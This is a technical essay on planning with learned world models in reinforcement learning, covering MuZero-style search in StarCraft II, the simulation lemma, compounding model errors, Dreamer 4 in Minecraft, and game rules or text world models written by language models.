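Schrittwieser and colleagues state that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. But the representation function can use past observations, so a latent state could record that an enemy walked into the woods ten seconds ago. Hubert and colleagues added an LSTM to Sampled MuZero for this purpose and got good results in control tasks where the agent could not observe everything.

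Those tasks had no opponent. In poker, even with its learned forward model, a MuZero search from one latent state would not work out a strategy for all of a player's possible hands together.

### A MuZero-style agent in StarCraft II

DeepMind later tried this kind of search in StarCraft II, which has hidden information and an opponent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) set up a benchmark in which agents learn only from recordings of about 1.4 million human games by players in the top 22%. Agents could play the real game for evaluation, but not to collect more training data.

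The MuZero-style agent learned to predict human actions and the winner of each game, both from the current situation and from latent states several steps ahead. It used MCTS only during play. At each decision, the search considered 20 actions sampled from the policy, and sampling more did not help.

The search could change only two parts of an action, its type and the delay before the next one. The agent's imitation of human players determined the rest, including which units acted and where. The model also had no separate moves for the opponent, so the dynamics function had to account for the opponent's likely behavior when predicting the next latent state. In Go, MuZero's search tries the opponent's replies one by one.

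| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the "very hard" built-in opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,380 | 88% |
| MuZero-style agent, no search | 1,425 | 92% |
| Imitation, then further training on games won by top players | 1,485 | 95% |
| Best actor-critic agent, no search | 1,563 | 97% |
| MuZero-style agent with search | 1,578 | 95% |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

Search raised the agent's rating by 153 points, enough to win about 71% of games against the same agent without search. This made it the highest-rated agent trained only on recordings, though it also took longer to choose each action. A learned model can therefore support useful search in StarCraft II, even when the search controls only part of each action.

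The actor-critic agent came within 15 points without searching. It first learned by imitation, then used a value function to make the better actions in the recordings more likely. On this data, search during play and better training of the policy gave almost the same result.

AlphaStar's final version was far stronger than either, but it was trained in the league described earlier, with several orders of magnitude more computing power. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of search.

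Mathieu and colleagues also tried to train the policy on the results of the search, as MuZero does. The policy soon collapsed to a few actions whose values the network overestimated. In another test, they trained a new model to imitate the actions the search chose. Adding search to this new model made it play worse, so a second round of improvement failed.

They think the search picked actions that rarely or never appeared in the recordings and whose value estimates were too high. In self-play, an agent would try such an action, lose more often and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from recordings gets no such correction.

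## How errors in a learned model limit planning

Search with any learned model is prone to mistakes like those in the StarCraft II experiment, because small errors add up along a line of play and a search tends to pick the lines where errors make the outcome look best.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. It then predicts all the steps in a 100-step line correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

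| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 100 steps | 225 steps (30 seconds of Dota 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 (exact rules) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In practice, one wrong step tends to make the next prediction worse, because the model has to continue from a state that may never occur in the game. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that predicted states typically become more and more unrealistic as a model runs on its own output. For planning, errors matter mainly to the extent that they change the predicted value. Many are harmless, such as the wrong color for a lamp that never affects the reward.

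### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* puts an upper limit on the error in value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh, who published it in 2002.

Take one fixed policy. Let Q be its true action values and Q̂ the values it would have if the model were the real environment. Suppose that the rewards lie between 0 and r_max, that the model predicts them perfectly, and that it errs only about the next state. P gives the true probabilities of the next states and P̂ the model's. The one-step error ε is the largest L1 distance between the two:

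ε = max over s, a of Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|, summed over s′

The lemma then limits the largest error in any action value:

max over s, a of |Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)| ≤ γ · ε · r_max / (1 − γ)²

Many papers measure the one-step error by total variation, which is half the L1 distance, so their versions have an extra factor of 2.

Jamieson, in lecture slides from the University of Washington, derives the lemma from an exact identity:

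Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Here V^π is the policy's true value function, and P̂^π describes how the model moves from one state and action to the next under the policy. The factor (P − P̂)V^π is the error from one wrong prediction, and the inverse adds up these errors over all later steps. A wrong next state can change the value by at most about r_max / (1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. An error can occur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1 / (1 − γ), so multiplying the two gives the square in the bound.

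The bound is very pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.02, the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, and the bound allows a value error of 198. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is uninformative here. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this looseness to the way the usual proofs treat compounding errors.

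Suppose a player earns 1 point for every step on a road and never falls off, and future points are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of falling off at each step, after which the player earns nothing. The true value is 100 and the model's is 1 / (1 − 0.99 · 0.99) = 50.3, an error of 49.7. The usual proof in effect counts the loss from a fall at every step, even after the player has fallen. If the model's error doubles to 2%, the value error rises only to 66.4. Lobel and Parr's bound also grows more slowly than the model's error, and they prove that it cannot be improved.

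Even their bound describes the worst case, in which every error leads to the worst possible state. The 2022 survey also gives a version based on the average error over the training data, but it needs a second term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. That term matters for search because search is useful only if it finds something better than the current policy.

### Why search favors overestimated lines

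Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimates have random errors that average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search picks the action with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.154 on average, so the search tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses, even though the model's errors average 0 across all actions.

If the actions really are equally good, the choice itself does no harm. If the options also include a familiar action that is worth 0.1 and that the model values correctly, the search should always pick that one.

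| Unfamiliar actions, all worth 0 | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Chance that the search picks the familiar action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.154 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.251 | About 1 in 30 million |

A larger search makes the choice worse here because it creates more chances for one of the model's estimates to be too high. Stanford's *CS234 Problem Session 1 Solutions* prove a general version of this trade-off. The loss from planning with a wrong model is at most the value lost by considering only some policies, plus twice the largest error in the model's value estimates for those policies. Considering more policies lowers the first term but can raise the second.

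A search with exact rules can also pick an overestimated line of play, because its value estimates for the positions where it stops may be wrong. With a learned model, the line may not even lead to the predicted position.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues compared MuZero's model with the real dynamics of three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each task. They measured the value error as the difference between the total discounted reward that a sequence of actions earned in the real task and the total predicted by the model.

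For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew with their length. The longest sequences were ten steps, or five in *Breakout*, the same as in the model's training. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely the agent was to play a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also saved models at different points in training and used each to evaluate the agent's policies from other points. Every model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for later policies. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies'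 rewards to differ much.

In their main experiment, He and colleagues tested how well search works with such a model. They ran MuZero's search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the policy network's probabilities (the *policy prior*) or equal probabilities for all actions. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced the value network's estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model.

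| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy prior | Partly successful, far below the true model | Failed completely | Failed completely |
| With the policy prior | Better than the policy alone, but gained much less than with the true model | Better than the policy alone, but gained much less than with the true model | No better than the policy alone |

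The prior saves time in AlphaZero, and in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. A check in Cart Pole supported this. With the prior, the search stayed closer to what the policy would do, and the action sequences it simulated had smaller value errors.

The normal version of MuZero, which uses its value network at the leaves, played much better than its policy alone in all three tasks. Some of that benefit may come from the value network rather than the model. The tasks are also far simpler than Go. In Go, MuZero's long searches worked as well as AlphaZero's, although those searches also used a policy prior.

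Errors in a learned model limit search's ability to find new strategies. The rules of Go are just as accurate after a strange move as after a common one, so AlphaZero can check a sacrifice that its policy would almost never play. MuZero's learned model is least reliable for such moves. If the model does not predict that a new strategy works, searching deeper will not reveal the strategy.

An agent that keeps playing the real game can still discover new strategies in small steps. It tries a slightly unusual action found by the search, and the model learns from the result. But a strategy may help only after a long series of unfamiliar actions, as in AlphaStar's example of learning to use aircraft. The model cannot predict the value of such a strategy until the agent has carried out much of it.

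### What planning contributes to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues quantified their finding that search helps MuZero more in training than in play. Their eight tasks included 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Only one step of lookahead, for training targets | 46.7% |
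| Full search to choose actions in training | 66.7% |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Limiting the searches used in training to two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

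The researchers also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal search, possibly because of compounding errors. They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which helps explain why MuZero's Atari scores leveled off with longer searches. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, so the learned model may have limited the search. However, the simulator also contains information about when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent cannot tell from the screen. In *Hero*, another Atari game, more simulations did not help. Across the tasks, the median gain was only about 2 points, so a longer search had little room to improve the score in most of them.

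Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and examines every action in turn, and it performed very poorly even with the real simulator. Their version of Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, which worked much worse than following the policy without search. The value network had learned mostly from actions to which the policy gave high probability, so its estimates for the others were probably poor. The policy prior therefore protects a search from errors in both the model and the value function.

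Planning also gave limited help in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game gained slightly from search in new mazes, but their scores dropped sharply when they ran more than 125 simulations with the learned model. Searching with the real simulator helped more, though still much less than training on the new mazes.

### When a learned model beats stored experience

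Experience replay returns the same data that a perfect model would for steps an agent has already taken. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore argue that a learned model, which is imperfect, has no advantage over replay if it only reproduces those steps.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a system by Kaiser and colleagues, had learned to play from about two hours of experience per game by training only on a model's predictions. Its developers reported that it outperformed Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent that uses replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted Rainbow for small amounts of data, mainly by training it more often for each step of play and by counting 20 real rewards instead of 3 before relying on a value estimate.

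| | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Steps sampled for training | 15.2 million, from the model | 3.2 million, from the store |
| Games with the higher score | 9 | 17 |

Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. The comparison shows that replay can beat this particular use of a model, but learned models may still be useful for Atari games in other ways. MuZero, for example, uses its model to search.

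Training on a model's predictions can also make the value estimates grow without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, no rewards and a discount of 0.99. The value estimate is w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so the right answer is w = 0. Each state leads to either one with equal probability, so the average next estimate is 1.5w, and discounting makes the training target 1.485w. Training on state 1 moves w away from 0 because this target is larger than w, while training on state 2 moves it back. The real process visits state 1 half the time, but if state 1 gets more than about 68% of the updates, w grows forever.

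The model in this example is perfectly accurate. The failure occurs because how often each state appears in training differs from how often the model visits it. Uniform replay of complete games avoids this mismatch, at least in the simple linear case the researchers analyzed.

They expect a learned model to be more useful for choosing the next action. The agent may never have seen its current state before, so stored experience cannot show what would follow from each option. The model's mistakes are also less damaging. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent tries it, fails and collects the data needed to correct the model. In a small maze, searching deeper with a learned model improved the agent's choices.

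Errors may also do less damage in a backward model, which predicts what led to a given state. An error in a forward model gives a real state a false value, while an error in a backward model updates the value of an imagined state, which may do no harm if that state never occurs. In the same maze, agents trained with a backward model learned faster than those trained with a forward one.

### Short predictions

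*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) introduces MBPO, a method that limits compounding errors by making many short predictions from real states instead of a few long ones. MBPO picks a state from the agent's stored experience, runs the model for k steps under the current policy and trains the policy on the result. A value function estimates the rewards beyond those k steps.

To choose k, Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's real return. It equals the predicted return minus

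2 · r_max · [ γᵏ⁺¹ · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy, both in total variation. The first two terms shrink as k grows, because the predictions rely less on the old policy's behavior, while the last term grows with every predicted step. Comparing the penalty for k steps with the penalty for k − 1 shows that the kth step is worth adding as long as γᵏ⁻¹ · ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is above 0.10, the best length is zero.

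Under a first version of the bound, it was always best not to use the model, because the researchers had assumed that the model's accuracy falls quickly as the policy changes. When they measured this, the accuracy fell more slowly if the model had more training data. They report that MBPO learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and that its final performance matched that of the best model-free algorithms.

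MBPO also starts from stored states, but it uses its model to predict what would happen if the current policy acted there, rather than relying only on the record of what an older policy did. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between MBPO and van Hasselt and colleagues' argument for replay. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) counts this use of the current policy among the main advantages of such short predictions.

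### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

MBPO trains several models on different random samples of the data and picks one at random for each predicted step. The models tend to make different mistakes where data is scarce, so a policy cannot consistently exploit any one model's mistakes. Their disagreement also indicates where predictions are unreliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting its predictions accordingly.

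Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from uncertain values. In the earlier example with ten unfamiliar actions, a penalty of 0.2, twice the standard deviation, raises the chance of picking the familiar action from 18% to 99%. But the penalty can also make the search reject a better action. If there is only one unfamiliar action and its true value is 0.2, the search should pick it. It does so 84% of the time without the penalty, but only 16% of the time with it.

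### Smaller searches in 2026

Recent work on simulated robots and navigation often deliberately limits the search. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, QWM, that trains its policy and Q-function only on real experience and uses the model only to choose actions. QWM proposes eight actions, predicts what follows and averages the result with the Q-function's direct estimate. Looking two steps ahead generally worked best in the paper's comparison, although the listed settings for the main robot-arm tasks use four steps. Considering too many actions could also hurt performance, as in the example above.

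QWM learned faster than the same Q-learning methods without search. On four robot-arm tasks, it also outperformed TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, which use their models in training. Those two methods succeeded only at the easiest task, lifting an object. But the comparison with EfficientZero V2 is uneven, because QWM made 20 training updates per real step and EfficientZero V2 made 0.4, the setting its developers recommend.

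In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of search without changing the models. Most of the planners they tested use the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 action sequences, keeps those the model scores highest and draws the next 300 near them. The full search does this 30 times per decision, scoring 9,000 sequences in total. For each of 16 combinations of planner and task, Li and colleagues looked for a smaller search that performed about as well as the full one on a set of trial runs, then tested it on new runs.

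The smaller searches used 30.0% of the full amount on average, ranging from 3.3% to 80%. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the success rate fell by no more than 2 percentage points, and the largest drop was 6 points. The smaller search did better in eight combinations, and in one of them the success rate rose from 85% to 100% with a single round of 300 sequences. These results would be expected if extra rounds mostly exploited errors in the model, but the study did not test the cause, and small differences over 100 runs may be due to chance.

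Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a network to improve plans. The network uses 9 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method, and limits actions to the range seen in the training data to keep the model's predictions reliable. In a navigation task with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded in 99.3% of runs with one world model and 94.0% with another. The best other planners reached 92.7% with the first model and 53.3% with the second.

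## Learned and written substitutes for a missing simulator

A learned model can also help an agent that never searches. Dreamer, for example, trains its policy in its learned model and then acts directly from that policy, so it does not have to run the model between actions. Language models can also substitute for a simulator by writing a game's rules as a program or by predicting in text what an action will lead to.

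### How Dreamer trains on imagined play

Oh describes world models like Dreamer's with four functions:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  (memory)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)  (encoder)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)  (predictor)

x̂ₜ ~ p(x | hₜ, zₜ)  (decoder)

Here x is the screen, a is the action, and "~" means a random draw from a distribution. The vector h carries information from earlier steps, and z is the latent state at the current step. The encoder computes z from h and x, while the predictor predicts z from h alone.

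Dreamer repeats three steps:

1. It plays the real game with its current policy and stores the experience.
2. It trains the world model on the stored sequences. The decoder learns to reconstruct each screen, the predictor learns to match the encoder, and another output learns to predict the reward.
3. It trains the policy and a value function on imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a stored situation. The policy picks an action, H updates the memory, and the predictor draws the next latent state, which replaces the one the encoder would have computed from a real screen.

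The value function estimates the rewards that would follow an imagined sequence. As in PPO, training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but here the model predicts the outcome.

The predictor draws its latent states at random, so the model can represent chance. If the weakened Dota 2 hero walks toward the woods, an enemy should appear in about half of the imagined sequences.

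When Dreamer plays, it encodes the screen, updates its memory and samples an action from the policy. It does not simulate future steps during play, so the world model improves training but adds no search.

DreamerV3 used this method to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond and must first complete a long chain of tasks, including making wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a series of lessons adapted to the agent's progress. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

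The same paper tested which training signals mattered and found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the screen and much less on predicting rewards and values. MuZero's model, by contrast, is not trained to reconstruct the screen.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

DreamerV3 still needed the real game to collect experience. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), instead learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not enter the real game until its final test.

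Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video. One network compresses each frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from the preceding frames and actions. The second network starts from random noise and removes it in several passes, as image generators do. A standard version needed 64 passes per frame and generated 0.8 frames per second on an H100 GPU. Hafner and colleagues trained the network to take larger steps, so it needs only four passes. They also made the network design more efficient, and the final model generates 21 frames per second, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

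Next, Dreamer 4 learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it improves its policy on imagined sequences that start from recorded situations. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated one, because the world model is more likely to be accurate there.

Two design choices keep the model from predicting success too often. Half of the sequences in the agent's training data come from recordings in which the player completed one of the tasks, but Hafner and colleagues left these out when training the model to predict video. They also hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the model could have learned that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, whatever they do.

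In the test, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds, using images, a keyboard and a mouse. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Another agent, which started from Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, and learned only to imitate the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after training on imagined sequences than with its own imitation policy, and the gains were larger for items that take more steps to obtain.

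The diamond rate is low, but no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. The table compares Dreamer 4 with DreamerV3 and VPT, an OpenAI agent that imitated human play before practicing in the real game.

| Agent | Recorded play | Practice in the real game | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 272,500 hours | 194,000 hours | Keyboard and mouse |
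| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Simplified commands for making items |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | None | Keyboard and mouse |

However, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Dreamer 4's large world model is slower to sample from than those of earlier Dreamers. The slower sampling matters less in training than it would in a search that has to finish before the next action.

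### How long generated games stay consistent

People can also play inside such models. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) describes DIAMOND, an agent trained in a model that generates images by removing noise. Its mean score was 146% of the human level on a standard test that allows about two hours of experience per Atari game. The same kind of model, trained on recordings of the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, produced a playable imitation of the game. According to Hafner and colleagues, this imitation covers one level and predicts accurately only over short periods.

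Genie 3, a 2025 model from Google DeepMind, generates a much wider variety of scenes. Its only controls are camera movements and a single "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not compare it directly with their Minecraft model. They also say that models of this type still have trouble with exact game mechanics and often need many graphics processors to run one scene in real time.

Hafner and colleagues tested models that accept Minecraft's controls by asking a human player to complete 16 tasks inside the generated game, such as building a wall or riding a boat.

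| World model | Memory | Frames per second on one H100 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 0.8 seconds | 2 | Not tested |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 second | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, small | 1.6 seconds | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis, large | 1.6 seconds | About 5 | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 21 | 14 of 16 |

In the large version of Oasis, whole structures that nobody had built soon appeared after a player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model handled building correctly, but the items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game".

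The memory column shows how far back the model's memory reaches, not how long the model can run. Dreamer 4's model can generate frames indefinitely. But if the player turns away from a house for more than 9.6 seconds, the model's memory no longer contains a frame showing the house, and the model may generate something else in its place.

This would be a serious problem in Dota 2, because the model would have no record of an enemy hero ten seconds after the hero walked into the fog. The model would also have to track health, gold and items exactly for ten players over 45 minutes, and show each team only what that team can see.

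A model like Dreamer 4's would also be too slow for search. If it generated one frame for each of OpenAI Five's steps, a search of 800 simulations would need 800 frames, which would take about 38 seconds at 21 frames per second. The earlier estimate for the real engine was 3.2 seconds. Generating several lines of play in parallel would reduce the time, but OpenAI Five has only 0.133 seconds for each action.

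A program can start such a model from any recorded situation and try different actions from there, which OpenAI's interface to Dota 2 did not allow. For training, though, OpenAI already had the exact engine, and a generated game would have been a less accurate substitute.

### Rules written by a language model

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, write a game's forward model as a Python program. They gave it the rules in English and records of five games between players who moved at random. The program had to compute the next state, the legal moves, what each player can see, the probabilities of chance events and the rewards.

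The first version often contains mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into a test. If the program predicts the wrong result or crashes, the language model receives the error message and revises the code. The system keeps several versions and usually revises one that passes many tests or has had few revisions. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

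During play, MCTS runs 1,000 simulations on the finished program before each move. The search doesn't call the language model, though in two of the games it uses a value function that the model wrote in advance.

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In the five games without hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of new moves correctly, after an average of 2 to 17 calls to the language model. The researchers then combined each program with search and played it against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in 200 games of each type.

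| Game | Result for the program with search | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 wins | 189 |
| Leduc poker | Average payoff 0.76 to −0.76 | 0 |
| Bargaining | Average payoff 8.85 to 4.02 | 1 |
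| Gin rummy | Average payoff 122 to −122 | 199 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War (new) | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. But players forfeited if they tried an illegal move or ran out of time, and the test did not tell them which moves were legal. The results in backgammon, generalized chess and gin rummy therefore mostly show that Gemini had trouble making legal moves. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that the search chose stronger moves.

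Gin rummy shows that the forfeits can be misleading. Even after 500 calls, the program predicted only about 75% to 79% of new moves correctly. It lost slightly on average against an opponent that moved at random, and it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the real rules.

#### Accurate programs that still lose

Lehrach and colleagues also compared each program with a search that used the game's real code. They describe the two as about equally strong in all five games without hidden information. In their detailed results, however, the generated program won only 15 of 200 backgammon games, although it had predicted 99.9% of new moves correctly.

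*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that accuracy on random play does not show that a program is good enough to use in play. Suppose a rule matters on one in 10,000 moves in random games. If the five recorded games contain 250 moves, there is a 2.5% chance that the rule comes up in them, so a program without the rule would usually pass every test. But if breaking the rule makes a line look like a win, the search may steer play toward that line in every game.

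Search with a learned network has the same weakness, but a person can find and correct a missing rule in a program by reading the code.

#### Hidden cards

For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that takes one player's actions and observations and guesses a complete history of the game so far, including the cards dealt to the other players. The system runs this history through the program and checks that it reproduces everything the player has seen. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of function a standard part of such programs.

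The search, called information set MCTS, starts each simulation from a different guess but keeps one set of statistics for all the states the player cannot tell apart. In the earlier example, a search that planned separately for empty and occupied woods wrongly valued waiting at 0.2. Information set MCTS has to choose the same action in both cases, so it correctly values waiting at 0.

The system's tests check only that a guessed history is possible, not how likely it is. A poker opponent who has just made a large bet is more likely to hold a strong hand, but a function that guesses histories can pass every test without accounting for this. Unlike the belief-based poker programs, the search also does not work out how often to bluff.

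In most of these experiments, the recorded games included the hidden cards, although players could not see them during play. Lehrach and colleagues then removed the hidden cards from the records too. In the bargaining game, the share of the guessing function's histories that fit new observations fell from 100% to 67%. The programs still matched or beat Gemini in most games, and in Hand of War they did better than before, winning 95 games and losing 67. The researchers suggest that the language model was free to invent a simpler description of that game.

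#### Search and training on the same program

A written program can also serve as a training environment. Lehrach and colleagues trained PPO agents inside the generated programs for 10 million steps each and played them against MCTS on the same programs. MCTS won all 200 games of Connect Four and 196 of 200 in backgammon. In games with hidden information, PPO was ahead in bargaining and Hand of War, and MCTS was ahead in Leduc poker and Quadranto.

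The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because its agents had trained only against opponents that moved at random. The result still fits the pattern in Go, where search improves play a great deal when the forward model is accurate and the players can see the full game state.

For small games, a written program can have every property that search needs. It can be exact, it is fast enough for 1,000 simulations per move, and it can start from any state. The Dota 2 engine, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, is far harder to reproduce than gin rummy. Newer language models may write longer programs correctly, but a Dota 2 program would also have to run faster than the original engine to make search practical.

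### Checking a written program against an Atari emulator

Atari games allow a more direct check, because the emulator can show what would have happened after each action. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that imitate four Atari games. The model worked from recorded changes in the positions of objects on the screen and from a file describing the objects, controls and layout.

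At each decision, the test saves the emulator's state and tries every possible action in both the program and the emulator, holding each one for 8 frames (16 in *Skiing*). A prediction counts as correct only if it puts the player's character on exactly the same pixel as the emulator does. A second language model receives the program's predictions for all the actions and chooses one. This method looks ahead during play, but only by one held action and without a search tree.

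In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program's predictions for the chosen action were correct 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs. Yet the player reached five of the game's eight subgoals with either system, with a language model that predicted the results directly, and with the emulator itself, whose predictions are perfect. The planner apparently could not use better predictions. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the planner, the player reached all eight subgoals using the emulator's predictions, but again reached five using each of the three learned sources.

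Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of prediction sources across games and planners. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. Each result came from a single run, so this is weak evidence that accuracy helps.

The programs work best in *Assault*, where 91% of predictions were correct on average across five planners. They always predict the same outcome for the same input, so they cannot represent enemies that appear or move at random. They also receive only the visible objects, so they cannot distinguish situations that look identical on screen but differ in hidden ways.

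### Language models that keep track of the board

A language model can also serve as the forward model. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model that reliably tracks the board through whole games and makes legal moves. They used it for two kinds of search.

In external search, an ordinary search program builds the tree and the language model predicts the board after each move, so the program needs no separate game engine. In what the researchers call internal search, the language model writes out moves, replies and evaluations before choosing a move. This leaves a written trace, unlike lookahead that happens inside the network.

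In both methods, a wrong board makes everything after it unreliable. External search stores each position outside the model, so the program can return to an earlier board without reconstructing it. In written-out search, the model also has to recover earlier boards itself, and the length of the text limits how many positions it can examine.

Lehrach and colleagues cite this work, along with DeepMind's chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, as evidence that specially trained models can play strongly. They contrast these with general language models, which often miss tactics several moves deep. Both methods search during play, as AlphaZero does, but with a learned forward model rather than an exact one.

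### Text world models

Many language-model agents work in settings with no written rules, such as websites. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews *text world models*, which take a situation and an action and describe the result in text. The result might be a new web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Some of these models are language models that predict the result directly, and others are programs written by a language model.

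In simple text games with a fixed structure, trained language models predict about 99% of single steps correctly. Web pages are harder to predict because they can run to thousands of tokens. An action usually changes only a few of those tokens, so many systems predict only the change. Li and colleagues report that short descriptions of changes worked about as well as full pages for looking a few steps ahead, but got worse fastest over longer sequences.

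Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Imagine-then-Plan* whether such predictions help an agent choose its actions. Their agent imagines a single sequence of steps, up to a set limit, and reviews it before deciding what to do. Unlike MCTS, it does not compare several branches.

The agent also learns how far to look ahead. For each expert action a* in the training data, the researchers picked the number of steps k that gives the highest

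log p(a* | s, imagined k steps) − λ · k

Here p is the probability that the agent gives to the expert's action, and λ is a penalty for each imagined step. Suppose λ is 0.1 and log p is −1.2 without lookahead, −0.7 with two steps and −0.65 with four. The scores are then −1.2, −0.9 and −1.05, so the agent learns to look two steps ahead in that situation.

The table gives success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), unfamiliar science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

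| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, reasons but does not use a world model | 17.1% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| RAP, MCTS with the language model as its own world model | 27.9% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Imagine-then-Plan without training the policy | 35.7% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
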